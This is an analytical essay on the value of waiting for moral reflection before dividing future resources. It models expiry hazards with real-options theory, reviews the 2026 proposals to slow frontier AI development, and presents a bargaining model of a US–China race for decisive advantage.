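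Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. With advanced technology, people could pursue their final aims directly. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both welcome better medicine, but they might fill a galaxy with very different lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

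They also think past moral progress is weak evidence of future agreement. People raised with modern values will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. Some of the progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

Their main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality:

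- If there are objective moral facts, the truth may strike most people as alien. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they would then feel obliged to act.
- If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up in the same place. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would need to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

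Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic. However, people might choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, as politicians usually do, or might not want the advice. For example, someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to conclude they should spend the money on strangers.

This argument gives more reason to doubt that reflection will produce complete agreement than to doubt that it will produce useful learning. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a high standard because they assume that a few remaining moral mistakes could lose most of the future's value. Reflection could fall far short of that standard and still improve a division, for example by persuading two of five parties to drop a claim that rested on a factual error.

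Their own answer to the lack of agreement is trade. People with common-sense values might be content with the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want to create as much wellbeing as possible, settle all the other galaxies. Each group would get most of what it wants, so a minority with better values could achieve a lot without converting anyone. But such trades are harder when both groups value each additional galaxy as much as the last, and the arrangement could go badly wrong if groups threaten to create things others find terrible.

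Trade also requires the minority to have something to offer, and a small group that later discovers the moral truth will have nothing if one party has already taken everything. An early division would protect against this. Each party could still reflect on how to use its share, and would lose only the chance to revise the sizes of the shares. The less people expect reflection to bring rival views together, the less they give up by fixing the shares early.

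Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, think people should mostly act as though humans, and even aliens and AI systems, would broadly converge under good conditions, partly because the future would then be worth much more and efforts to improve it would achieve more. If they are right, a small chance of agreement deserves more weight than its probability alone would justify. The two-view example leaves this out because it gives every world the same maximum value.

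### Learning or drifting

Values can also change without improving. Christiano, in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, worries that competition pushes people to become whatever helps them win and to believe whatever spreads most easily. Rivals who wait through a technological race could end it with different values but no better reasons for holding them.

Christiano suggests that each person's AI systems could earn money, fight and provide protection while the person thought about what to do with the resources. If the AI systems were loyal and competent enough, the struggle between them would have little effect on the person's conclusions. Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit this plan well, because people need to talk to each other to reflect, and the same conversations give them opportunities to manipulate each other.

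In the comments, Wei Dai raises nearly the opposite concern. Competition may have kept human reasoning sound, because groups with bad standards of argument lost ground to groups with better ones. Without it, standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Neither Dai nor Christiano has data that could settle the matter, but Dai guesses that humanity will lose more than half of the future's potential value to poor deliberation. Christiano guesses a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, plus another 10% from ones that are harder to avoid, and sees little evidence that societies get permanently worse at thinking.

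Even a person reflecting in complete safety could be led astray. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay that assumes there are no objective moral facts, imagines someone in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser and the ability to run experiments on simulated copies of herself. Her conclusions might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments, how the adviser phrased them, or whether she was lonely. She would also have to decide how to reflect before she began, and she would already need some convictions to make that decision. If she trusts herself to design a long series of simulated experiments, she may have as much reason to trust some of her present moral views.

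The two-view example shows roughly how accurate reflection has to be. Suppose, as before, that reflection produces a firm conclusion with probability 0.3, but that some of those conclusions come from persuasion. The decision-maker believes whatever she concludes and gives all the resources to that view. If her conclusion is right with probability q, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3q, which is more than the 0.72 from committing now only if q is above 0.72. If q is 0.5, waiting is worth about 0.65, so committing at the start would have been better.

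The loss comes from misplaced certainty. If she knew that her conclusions were right only half the time, she would ignore them and still get 0.72. A careful reflector might therefore repeat the process with different advisers and orders of argument, and trust only the conclusions that recurred, though this would not reveal a bias that every attempt shared. The retreat in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole* would allow such repetition, and the essay treats results that vary between attempts as a sign of an unreliable method.

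The same essay defends deferring to reflection to some degree. If there are moral facts, careful reflection is probably the best way to find them. If there are none, what a person would value after becoming wise and well informed may still matter to her.

### Theories without a common scale

The foundation head assumed that a QALY is equally valuable whether or not hens matter, but she could have compared the two views differently. MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone who comes to think humans and animals count equally might value animals more than before or humans less. They accept both as possible views, each with its own credence.

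How she scales the two views can greatly change the value of information, even if her credences and the facts about hens and nets stay the same. Suppose she sets the value of the better grant on each view at 100,000 units. If hens matter, the campaigns are then worth 100,000 units and the nets only 2,632. The answer is now worth 1% of the difference, or about 970 units, and she should pay around $98,000 for it instead of $3.7 million.

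The two-view example also makes an unstated choice of scale by giving both views the same maximum value. If getting the decision right mattered twice as much when B was true, the best split would give A 36% and B 64%, almost the reverse of the original. Full knowledge would then add 0.40 to the value of waiting, rather than 0.28.

Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty & Information Value*, argues that value can be compared between moral theories only some of the time, and suggests that without such comparisons the value of learning about value may not be well defined. When comparisons fail, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which scales the theories' scores to have equal variance across the options. But Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this and other methods of avoiding comparisons can recommend a series of choices that is worse,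 according to every theory, than the opposite series. This is a problem for a plan to reflect first and divide later, because such a plan is a series of choices.

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds a problem even when everything is on one scale. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32, or give it up for an even chance of a mug worth 96. She thinks she ought either to maximise expected value or to follow a particular rule that gives less weight to uncertain gains, and considers the two equally likely to be correct. The gamble is worth 48 under the first rule, so she should take it, but only 24 under the second, so she should keep the sticker.

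An oracle offers to tell Rita which rule is correct. After asking, she would gamble if the first rule is correct and keep the sticker if the cautious rule is, but she can't yet tell which. This plan scores 40 under the first rule and 22 under the cautious rule. Asking is therefore worse than simply gambling under both rules, and also when their scores are averaged, even though it seems obvious that she should ask. Russell concludes that the argument for moral information in *Moral Uncertainty* does not work in every case.

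Russell's fix is to apply each rule only to the situations in which it is correct. Asking then scores 40, the average of 48 and 32, while gambling scores 36, so Rita should ask. But if caution of this kind might be rational, the new method sometimes implies that people should avoid ordinary factual information. Since dividing resources is partly a way to avoid risk, someone unsure how much caution is reasonable is in a position rather like Rita's.

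Russell also proves that a person can always welcome moral information without having a common scale for moral theories in advance. She scores the options under each theory, keeping that theory's ranking, and adds up the scores. The proof shows that learning is worthwhile if it requires no sacrifice. It doesn't determine how much weight each theory should have, so she can't use it to decide how many years of delay to accept.

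### Findings nobody has thought of

Every calculation so far has started with a list of possible answers. MacAskill and colleagues say that a proper estimate would cover every way a person might change her mind, but admit it would be very hard to calculate. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to introduce moral arguments that humans might never have considered. If so, the most important discoveries may be missing from the list.

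A rough remedy is to reserve some credence for a view nobody has yet described. In the two-view example, reserving 10% leaves 54% for A and 36% for B. Committing to the best split between A and B is now worth 0.65, because it achieves nothing if the unknown view is true. With a 0.3 chance of learning which view is true, even if it is the unknown one, waiting is worth 0.75. The gain from waiting rises from 0.08 to about 0.11, so an estimate of that gain that ignores unforeseen views is probably somewhat too low.

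The size of this correction depends on the 10% figure, which is invented, and the past offers only loose guidance about what it should be. New ideas could also do harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention ideas so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them and then can't give them up. Someone who expects many such ideas has less reason to wait.

In a comment on dividing up space in advance, Christiano finds it hard to see how people could understand the situation well enough to agree directly on a fair compromise. He thinks they would more likely agree on a process for deciding that is flexible enough to handle surprises. That would still be a commitment, but it would leave the shares open to new arguments.

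### Learning alongside a rival

An undecided person who learns more can usually expect to make better decisions, but a party with rivals also has to consider what the rivals will do with the same knowledge. Tomasik (2013), in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, gives an example in which research would help one party, B, act more effectively and gain $1,000. But the results would also reach a rival, A, who would gain $10,000 by changing course, and A's new actions would cost B $3,000. B is better off if nobody does the research, even though the two parties together would gain $8,000 from it.

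Tomasik identifies three conditions that make shared information more likely to help a party: the party has more resources than its rival, the two currently favour opposite policies, and learning tends to bring their policies together. The second condition matters because a party whose rival already opposes it has little to lose if the rival reconsiders. If the two support the same policy for different reasons, new information could end their alliance.

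The third condition connects this problem to convergence. Tomasik considers utilitarians who care mainly about preventing suffering and others who care more about creating happiness. Both groups oppose factory farming and would welcome research on how to end it. But they may disagree sharply about settling space, which could create a great deal of both happiness and suffering. If more research mainly helps the second group settle space faster, the first group may lose by contributing to it. The same could happen between value systems waiting to divide the future, separately from any effect of learning who is likely to win.

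Tomasik replies that the party who gains can pay the party who loses. If A pays B $6,000 for the research, each ends up $4,000 better off. No price works when the harm is larger than the benefit, as when A would gain only $3,000 and B would lose $10,000, though Tomasik suspects that such cases are less common. Charging for research is difficult in practice, and Tomasik recommends sharing by default because openness earns goodwill and brings useful criticism. That advice suits researchers in different moral camps better than it suits rival states. A state that expects compensation for what its rival learns needs an enforceable promise, and two states that could enforce such promises could probably also enforce a division.

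## How a risk of expiry changes the best time to commit

Every estimate of moral reflection so far has assumed that the parties can still divide the future once they finish thinking. But if the chance to divide it expires first, anyone still waiting gets the no-deal future, just as if they had decided never to commit.

### The break-even hazard

Two periods are enough to show the basic effect. As before, Vn is the value of never committing, and Vl is the value of waiting, learning and then deciding. If the window closes between the periods with probability h, waiting is worth (1 − h)Vl + hVn. Subtracting Vn from this, and from the value of committing now, gives a new version of the earlier rule. The decision-maker should commit now only if

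NPV > (1 − h)(QOV + SOV).

The quasi-option value (QOV) and simple option value (SOV) shrink by the same factor, because neither new knowledge nor the ability to act later is any use once the window has closed. The net present value (NPV) of committing now does not shrink, provided that an agreement signed today would outlast whatever closes the window. The *break-even hazard* is the value of h at which committing now and deferring are equally good:

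h = 1 − NPV/(QOV + SOV).

In the two-view example, committing now has a net value of 0.22. If reflection always finds the true view, the two option values add up to 0.50, so the break-even hazard is 56%. The decision-maker should wait even if the window is slightly more likely to close than to stay open, because by waiting she gains 0.28 if it stays open and loses only 0.22 if it closes.

The break-even hazard falls quickly when reflection is less reliable:

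| What reflection achieves | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|
| It always finds the true view | 1.00 | 56% |
| It finds the true view with probability 0.3, and otherwise teaches nothing | 0.80 | 27% |
| It always gives an answer, which is right 75% of the time | 0.80 | 25% |
| It succeeds with probability 0.3, and people in power follow it half the time | 0.76 | 16% |
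| It always gives an answer, which is right 60% of the time | 0.73 | 5% |

The break-even hazard also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value rose linearly with the true view's share, her best option today would be to back view A alone, for a net value of only 0.10. With reflection succeeding at 0.3, the break-even hazard would be 55% instead of 27%. She would have less to lose if the window closed, since a division would not have helped her much.

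These percentages cover the whole period of reflection. A total hazard of 27% corresponds to 3.2% a year if reflection takes ten years, or 1.1% a year if it takes thirty.

### Waiting year by year

Reflection could also succeed, or the window could close, at any moment. Let m be the yearly rate at which the decision-maker might discover the true view, and L the yearly rate at which the window might close. A short wait gives her a chance proportional to m of gaining 0.28 and a chance proportional to L of losing 0.22. She should keep waiting as long as 0.28m is greater than 0.22L, so L must be below about 1.26m. If she has a 3% chance a year of discovering the true view, the break-even value of L is 3.8% a year. As long as neither rate changes, she faces the same comparison every year, so she should either commit at once or wait until she discovers the true view or the window closes.

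In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies a similar trade-off. Delaying superintelligence gives safety research time to make it less likely to kill everyone, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. He cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The corresponding quantity for a division agreement is its advantage over no deal, so the parties should wait while they expect that advantage to grow faster, in percentage terms, than the yearly hazard.

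Bostrom also finds that the best launch date is latest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The two-view example shows the same pattern if the parties have to fix the signing date in advance, as they might for a treaty conference. With a hazard of 2% a year, they should sign immediately if moral discovery takes a century on average. If it takes 20 years on average, they should set the date about 13 years ahead, and if it takes one year, about 3 years ahead. So an optimist and a pessimist about moral progress might both want to sign fairly soon.

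### The hazard as an addition to the discount rate

In both of these versions, the parties learn all at once. If news arrives gradually, they need a threshold for committing, which the standard formula put at twice the cost for an option that never expires. McDonald and Siegel also solve a case where the project's benefit can drop to zero at a random date and stay there. A firm that delays a new product faces this risk, because a competitor might release a better one.

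McDonald and Siegel find that the firm can use the same formula as before if it adds the hazard L to the discount rate r. A gain that the firm plans to collect in t years arrives only if the opportunity still exists, which has probability exp(−Lt) when the hazard is constant. Ordinary discounting multiplies the gain by exp(−rt), so the combined factor is exp(−(r + L)t), the same as discounting at the rate r + L. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), an explanatory essay, gives the example of an offer that has only a 60% chance of arriving, which a person should value at 60% of what it would otherwise be worth. McDonald and Siegel derive their result by valuing the option for each possible expiry date and averaging over the dates.

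With a volatility of 20% a year, no average growth and a discount rate of 4%, the equation for the root e is now

0.02e(e − 1) = 0.04 + L,

and the required ratio of benefit to cost is still e/(e − 1).

| Hazard per year (L) | Average life of the window | Required benefit/cost ratio | Value of waiting when benefit equals cost, as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 2.00 | 25% |
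| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 1.50 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 1.33 | 11% |
| 0.36 | 2.8 years | 1.25 | 8% |

The first few percentage points of hazard lower the irreversibility premium the most. Raising the hazard from zero to 8% a year halves the premium from 100% to 50%, but halving it again takes another 28 percentage points.

No finite hazard eliminates the premium. Even reducing it to 10% would require a hazard so high that the window lasted less than six months on average. The premium persists because parties who would barely gain from an agreement lose almost nothing if the window closes, while a short wait might bring news that makes the agreement clearly worthwhile. A high hazard can justify accepting a moderately attractive division, but not one that barely improves on having no deal.

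The hazard also removes an odd feature of the model without expiry, in which very patient people should wait almost forever. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a hazard of only 2% a year lowers the required ratio from about 22 to 2.6. At a discount rate of 4%, the same hazard lowers it from 2 to 1.8. Philosophers who think future benefits should count fully and economists who discount them at market rates would still disagree about when to commit, but much less than they would without the hazard.

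For the decision-maker in the two-view example, the ratio of benefit to cost is 1.44, so by this formula she should commit once the hazard exceeds about 11% a year. The year-by-year calculation gave a threshold of 3.8%. The two figures differ mainly because the formula assumes more learning. It uses a volatility of 20%, while the 3% yearly chance of discovering the truth in the year-by-year calculation moves the ratio about as much as a volatility of 7%.

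McDonald and Siegel's proof also assumes that the chance of a drop to zero is unrelated to the other movements in the benefit. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for one undecided person who might lose control of her money. It fits rival states less well, because news that one is pulling ahead changes what an agreement is worth to each side and also makes the chance to agree more likely to expire. Raising the discount rate to account for expiry is therefore a first approximation at best for rival states.

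### When the hazard is not constant

There is little reason to expect a constant hazard, although assuming one is convenient. The window might close on a known date, such as the day a treaty lapses. McDonald and Siegel compare this to a patent, which gives its owner an option with a fixed end. On the last day, waiting has no value, so the owner should act if the benefit exceeds the cost at all. Before then, the required ratio of benefit to cost is higher and depends on the time remaining. No general formula gives the ratio for each date, but analysts can compute it by starting at the deadline and working backward.

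A known deadline reduces the value of waiting less than a constant hazard with the same average time to expiry. Suppose the window will stay open for exactly ten years, and the decision-maker again has a 3% chance a year of discovering the true view. She can reflect until the last day, with a 26% chance of discovering it, and still make the 69/31 split if she has learned nothing. Waiting is worth 0.79. If the window instead has a 10% hazard of closing each year, it also lasts ten years on average, but she should commit immediately, which is worth 0.72. In practice, nobody could leave negotiating how to divide the future to the last day, so the effective deadline would come years before the official one.

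If the hazard rises over time, the parties can wait while it is low. With a 3% yearly chance of discovery, the break-even hazard is 3.8% a year. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and grows by one percentage point each year, it reaches the break-even level in a little under three years, which is the best time to commit. Rivals in a technological race probably face a rising hazard, although they may not be able to tell how fast it is rising.

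When the hazard is falling, waiting can be better even if this year's risk alone would favor committing. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the window closes this year, but if it survives the year, it will stay open permanently and reflection will eventually succeed with probability 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.78, so she should accept this year's risk to reach the safe period after it, although 6% is well above the one-year threshold of 3.8%. The argument for committing during a crisis is therefore weaker if the crisis is likely to pass.

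A decision-maker who does not know the hazard can learn about it from how long the window has stayed open. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes a model of this situation that Sozou proposed in 1998. The hazard is fixed but unknown, and beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution, so low values are the most likely and very high ones are possible. If the average estimate today is k, it falls to k/(1 + kt) after t years without expiry. For example, an estimate of 5% a year falls to 3.3% after a decade.

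Uncertainty about the hazard can reverse the decision. If she is sure that the hazard is 5% a year, waiting for a discovery at 3% a year is worth 0.69, and she should commit. If 5% is only her average estimate, waiting is worth 0.75, and she should wait. The chance that her window has a low hazard raises the value of waiting by more than the chance of a high hazard lowers it.

This reasoning could easily mislead people about AI. A decade in which no country gained a decisive advantage with weak AI systems is little evidence about what will happen with strong ones, because survival is evidence only about hazards that were already present.

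### Uncertainty about the date of a bad event

Replacing a fixed ten-year deadline with a constant 10% annual risk of expiry keeps the average closing date the same but makes the actual date uncertain. In the two-view example, this made it best to commit earlier, although economists usually expect more uncertainty to delay irreversible steps. *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events* (Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda) studies when uncertainty about a date leads a firm to commit earlier.

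In the paper's example, a firm can launch a product at an unrecoverable cost of 7,000. Profits start at 625 a year and grow by 5% a year until the market matures, then shrink by 5% a year. The firm doesn't know when the market will mature, but the expected time is two years. If it waits, it gives up current profits, but it saves interest on the launch cost and might avoid launching just before profits start to fall.

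| Variance of the maturity date | Best time to launch (years from now) | Value of the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 560 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 627 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 598 |

The average date is two years away in each row. As the date becomes more uncertain, the firm should launch sooner. The value of its opportunity first rises and then falls, which also contradicts the usual rule that more uncertainty makes an option more valuable.

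Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda prove that spreading out the possible dates when market growth might end hastens the launch if and only if it lowers the hazard at the planned launch date. Greater spread can make both very early and very late dates more likely. Once the earliest dates have passed and the market is still growing, most of the remaining risk may lie far in the future, so the firm has less reason to wait. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda also point out that each month of continued growth helps the firm predict how much longer growth will last, unless the hazard is constant.

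Their result does not carry over directly to division agreements. The risk of a falling market is a reason to delay investing, because a fall hurts firms that have already invested, whereas the risk of a closing window is a reason to sign sooner, because closure hurts parties that have not yet signed. If the hazard of closure rises over time, more uncertainty about the closing date should therefore hasten an agreement when that uncertainty raises the hazard around the planned signing date. For both decisions, the chance that the bad event happens soon matters much more than how widely its possible dates are spread.

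A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would have no need for a new agreement and might also break an existing one. Suppose an agreement signed now has only a 50% chance of surviving such a takeover. If reflection has a 30% chance of succeeding, the break-even hazard rises from 27% to 43%, because committing now gives less protection. If the agreement had no chance of surviving, no hazard would be high enough to justify committing early. People who expect a takeover soon but think the winner would ignore any treaty therefore have little reason to rush into one.

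### Paying to keep the window open

The analysis so far treats the hazard as fixed, but states and companies might be able to lower it. If reflection has a 0.3 probability of succeeding, waiting is worth 0.80 − 0.30h, where h is the hazard, so lowering the hazard by one percentage point adds about 0.003 to the value of waiting. If reflection were certain to succeed, the same reduction would add 0.005.

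The same formula gives the most she should give up to reduce the hazard, but only while the hazard is below the break-even level of 27%. Above that level she would commit now and get 0.72 whatever the hazard was, so lowering it to 27% adds nothing. Cutting the hazard from 40% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.02, rather than the 0.06 the formula would give for all twenty points. A small reduction in a very high hazard may achieve nothing, and it could do harm if it persuaded people to wait when they should still commit.

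Money spent on lowering the hazard can't also be spent on improving reflection. When the hazard is 10%, lowering it by one percentage point is worth about as much as raising the chance that reflection succeeds by 1.2 points. The better use of the money therefore depends on which of these two changes costs less.

A slowdown may not help at all if it slows reflection as much as it lowers the hazard. In the year-by-year version, waiting is worth (m + 0.5L)/(m + L), where m is the discovery rate and L is the hazard. With a discovery rate of 3% and a hazard of 5%, that is 0.69. If a slowdown halved the hazard but didn't slow reflection, waiting would be worth 0.77, and the decision-maker should switch from committing to waiting. If it halved both rates, waiting would still be worth 0.69, because everything would take twice as long. This matters for AI because MacAskill expects superintelligent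 help to make moral reflection much faster, so a slowdown would postpone some of the learning along with the danger. The case for a slowdown is stronger for people who expect most of the learning to come from ordinary human debate.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. The full text appears in thezvi's commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that society "may need the option to buy time". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

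The statement therefore proposes acquiring something close to what economists call an option. A hypothetical extension of the two-view example shows why that could be worthwhile. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, and the decision-maker will learn which before she has to choose. If she has no way to slow the race, she waits at 10% and commits at 40%. If tools built in advance could cut the higher figure to 15%, she would wait in that case too and gain 0.04. The tools are worth 0.02 to her today, even though there is a 50% chance that she will never use them.

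Companies could slow down without a government, but none wants to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The signatories say the same about countries as well as companies.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it for safety research. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. Bostrom similarly finds that, for many settings of his model, the best plan is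 to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Both argue that time is worth more when people can learn faster, which fits the rule that compares the learning rate with the hazard.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements, including outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training. Anthropic has already begun a smaller version on its own. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14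 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These proposals are mainly about safety, and they would allow only a little more moral reflection. If the chance of discovering the true view is 3% a year, 90 extra days are worth about 0.002 in the two-view example. An extra year or two would be worth between 0.008 and 0.016 if the window could not close in that time. The parties might gain more by using the time to negotiate. An agreement is worth 0.22 more than no deal, so a delay that raised the chance of completing one by five percentage points would be worth 0.011. Amodei's September essay mentions more time for public deliberation, but neither the statement nor the essays' main proposals concern how to share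 the resources that AI may create.

Several of the objections imply that the purchase would not lower the hazard. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports President Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. If only American companies slowed down, the chance that someone gained a decisive advantage might even rise. Amodei, who shares part of this concern, rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with. That may be right, but each country would need to verify what the other was doing, which Amodei lists among the challenges.

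Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and smaller ones can't. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those anyone can download and modify. The criticism also partly applies to a division agreement, because a slowdown that froze the companies' or countries' relative positions would preserve the leader's leverage, and the others might reasonably ask for something in return.

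Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the July statement is too weak. The statement proposes using the time for security measures and stronger oversight, which Soares expects to be useless once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, the learning rate for these uses is close to zero, so having more time achieves little. Thezvi finds parts of this criticism too harsh and defends the statement's vague wording because it allowed people with very different views of the danger to sign.

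A slowdown might also be hard to end. An OpenAI employee who signed the statement and posts as viemccoy promised to fight a permanent pause and "endless unachievable gates". Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days has a clear end, but it doesn't depend on what anyone has learned by then. VandeHei and Allen describe an alternative proposed by OpenAI's founders, which would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. That ties the delay to learning, but the delay could last indefinitely if companies never proved their safeguards.

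So far, governments have gained very little time. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

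## How the gains from agreement shrink as the likely winner becomes clear

The chance to divide future resources can expire suddenly, on a date nobody can predict, but for rival states it may disappear gradually. As one state pulls ahead, it needs an agreement less, so it demands a larger share and may eventually want no agreement at all. This can happen while the states wait to learn more, because part of what they learn is which of them is likely to win.

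### Two powers and one prize

Moorhouse's essay for Forethought includes a small model of this process. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, exactly one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both powers know this, and they agree that the United States will win with probability p.

Each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has this property, and it gives the winner's 10,000 units a value of 4 and the loser's single unit a value of 0. If the United States wins with probability p, the race is worth 4p to it and 4(1 − p) to China. The certainty equivalent, the guaranteed number of units that a power values as much as the race, is 10^(4p) for the United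 States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China.

At even odds the race has a value of 2 to each power, and its certainty equivalent is only 100 units. Each would rather have 101 units for sure than a coin toss for 10,000. They can therefore agree on any division that gives both sides more than 1% of the total. The *surplus*, meaning the resources left over after each party receives the least it would accept in place of the no-deal gamble, is

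10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)),

or 9,800 units at even odds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus, as a share of the total | Least the leader would accept | Leader's share if the powers split the surplus equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1% | 50% |
| 70% | 94% | 6% | 53% |
| 80% | 84% | 16% | 58% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 95% | 37% | 63% | 82% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% | 96% |

Moorhouse gives the surplus for 50%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the other figures follow from the same formulas. In the last column, each power receives its certainty equivalent plus half of the surplus, under one simple bargaining rule among many.

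The trailing power would accept almost any share, since its certainty equivalent is never more than 1% of the total, so the limit on a deal comes from the leader. Both powers would accept an equal division of all the resources as long as p is between about 0.08 and 0.92, because at 0.92 the race becomes worth about 5,000 units to the leader.

Most of the surplus remains until the race is nearly decided. It falls by 14 percentage points as the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, but by 51 points as that chance rises from 90% to 99%. If the model is roughly right, two powers could still gain a great deal from an agreement after one of them has built a clear lead.

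### Why the surplus should fall, and who holds out

Moorhouse argues that the powers should expect the surplus to shrink over time, whatever the odds are now. The estimated American chance of winning, p, has no expected drift, because a rational estimate already reflects every trend that both sides can foresee. If they expected it to be 90% next year, they should put it at 90% today. The surplus is also concave in p, so it falls faster the further p moves from the middle. A step towards certainty therefore removes more surplus than an equal step towards even odds would add.

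Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to change that to 70% or 90%. The surplus from agreement is 84% of the total today. Next year it will be either 94% or 60%, for an average of 77%, a drop of 7 percentage points. The same 10-point shift in either direction would reduce the expected surplus by less than one point if the odds were even today, and by 18 points if the leader's chance were already 90%.

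In Moorhouse's model, the leader has a reason to wait and the trailing power does not, even though the trailing power's luck might turn. If the powers always split the surplus equally, a leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 58% of the resources by agreeing today. After the news, it would get either 53% or 70%, for an average of 61.5%. Waiting therefore transfers, on average, about 3.5% of all the resources from the trailing power to the leader.

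The trailing power can respond by offering better terms now. Because both powers dislike risk, the leader would take a sure 60.9% over the uncertain 61.5%, and the trailing power could offer up to 62.4% before it would rather wait. Both would therefore prefer a deal today at 61% or 62% to waiting. Moorhouse makes this argument in general form by appealing to the Coase theorem, under which parties who can bargain freely will claim any joint gain.

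The incentive to hold out also depends on the bargaining rule. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests dividing resources roughly in proportion to each party's chance of winning. A leader with an 80% chance would get 80% by signing today, or either 70% or 90% by waiting for the news. Waiting would add risk without raising its expected share, so both powers would want to sign at once.

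Tomasik nevertheless warns his own side, the small movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, against accepting a poor deal now, because he thinks the movement could grow a lot. He compares the choice to start-up founders deciding whether to accept an offer for their company. (Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.) If both sides agree on the odds, p already includes any expected growth, so that growth gives no reason to wait. Holding out for growth makes sense only for a party that thinks its rivals underrate it.

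The fall in the surplus overstates what the powers lose by waiting. In the example, the surplus falls by 7% of the total, but signing today instead of next year is worth only 1.5% of the total to the two powers combined, the difference between 60.9% and 62.4%. If they sign next year, they will still divide all 10,000 units. The surplus shrinks mostly because news makes the race less uncertain, which raises the least the powers would accept in its place. Apart from the danger that they never sign, they lose only because the terms are uncertain in the meantime.

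The next table shows this loss for two powers that start at even odds, so each could guarantee itself 50% by signing today. Instead they wait for news that is equally likely to improve either power's odds, and sign after hearing it.

| Odds after the news | Terms when they sign | Sure share that each values as highly as waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 53/47 | 49.9% |
| 80/20 | 58/42 | 49.4% |
| 90/10 | 70/30 | 45.9% |
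| 99/1 | 96/4 | 20.5% |
| Certainty | No deal | 1% |

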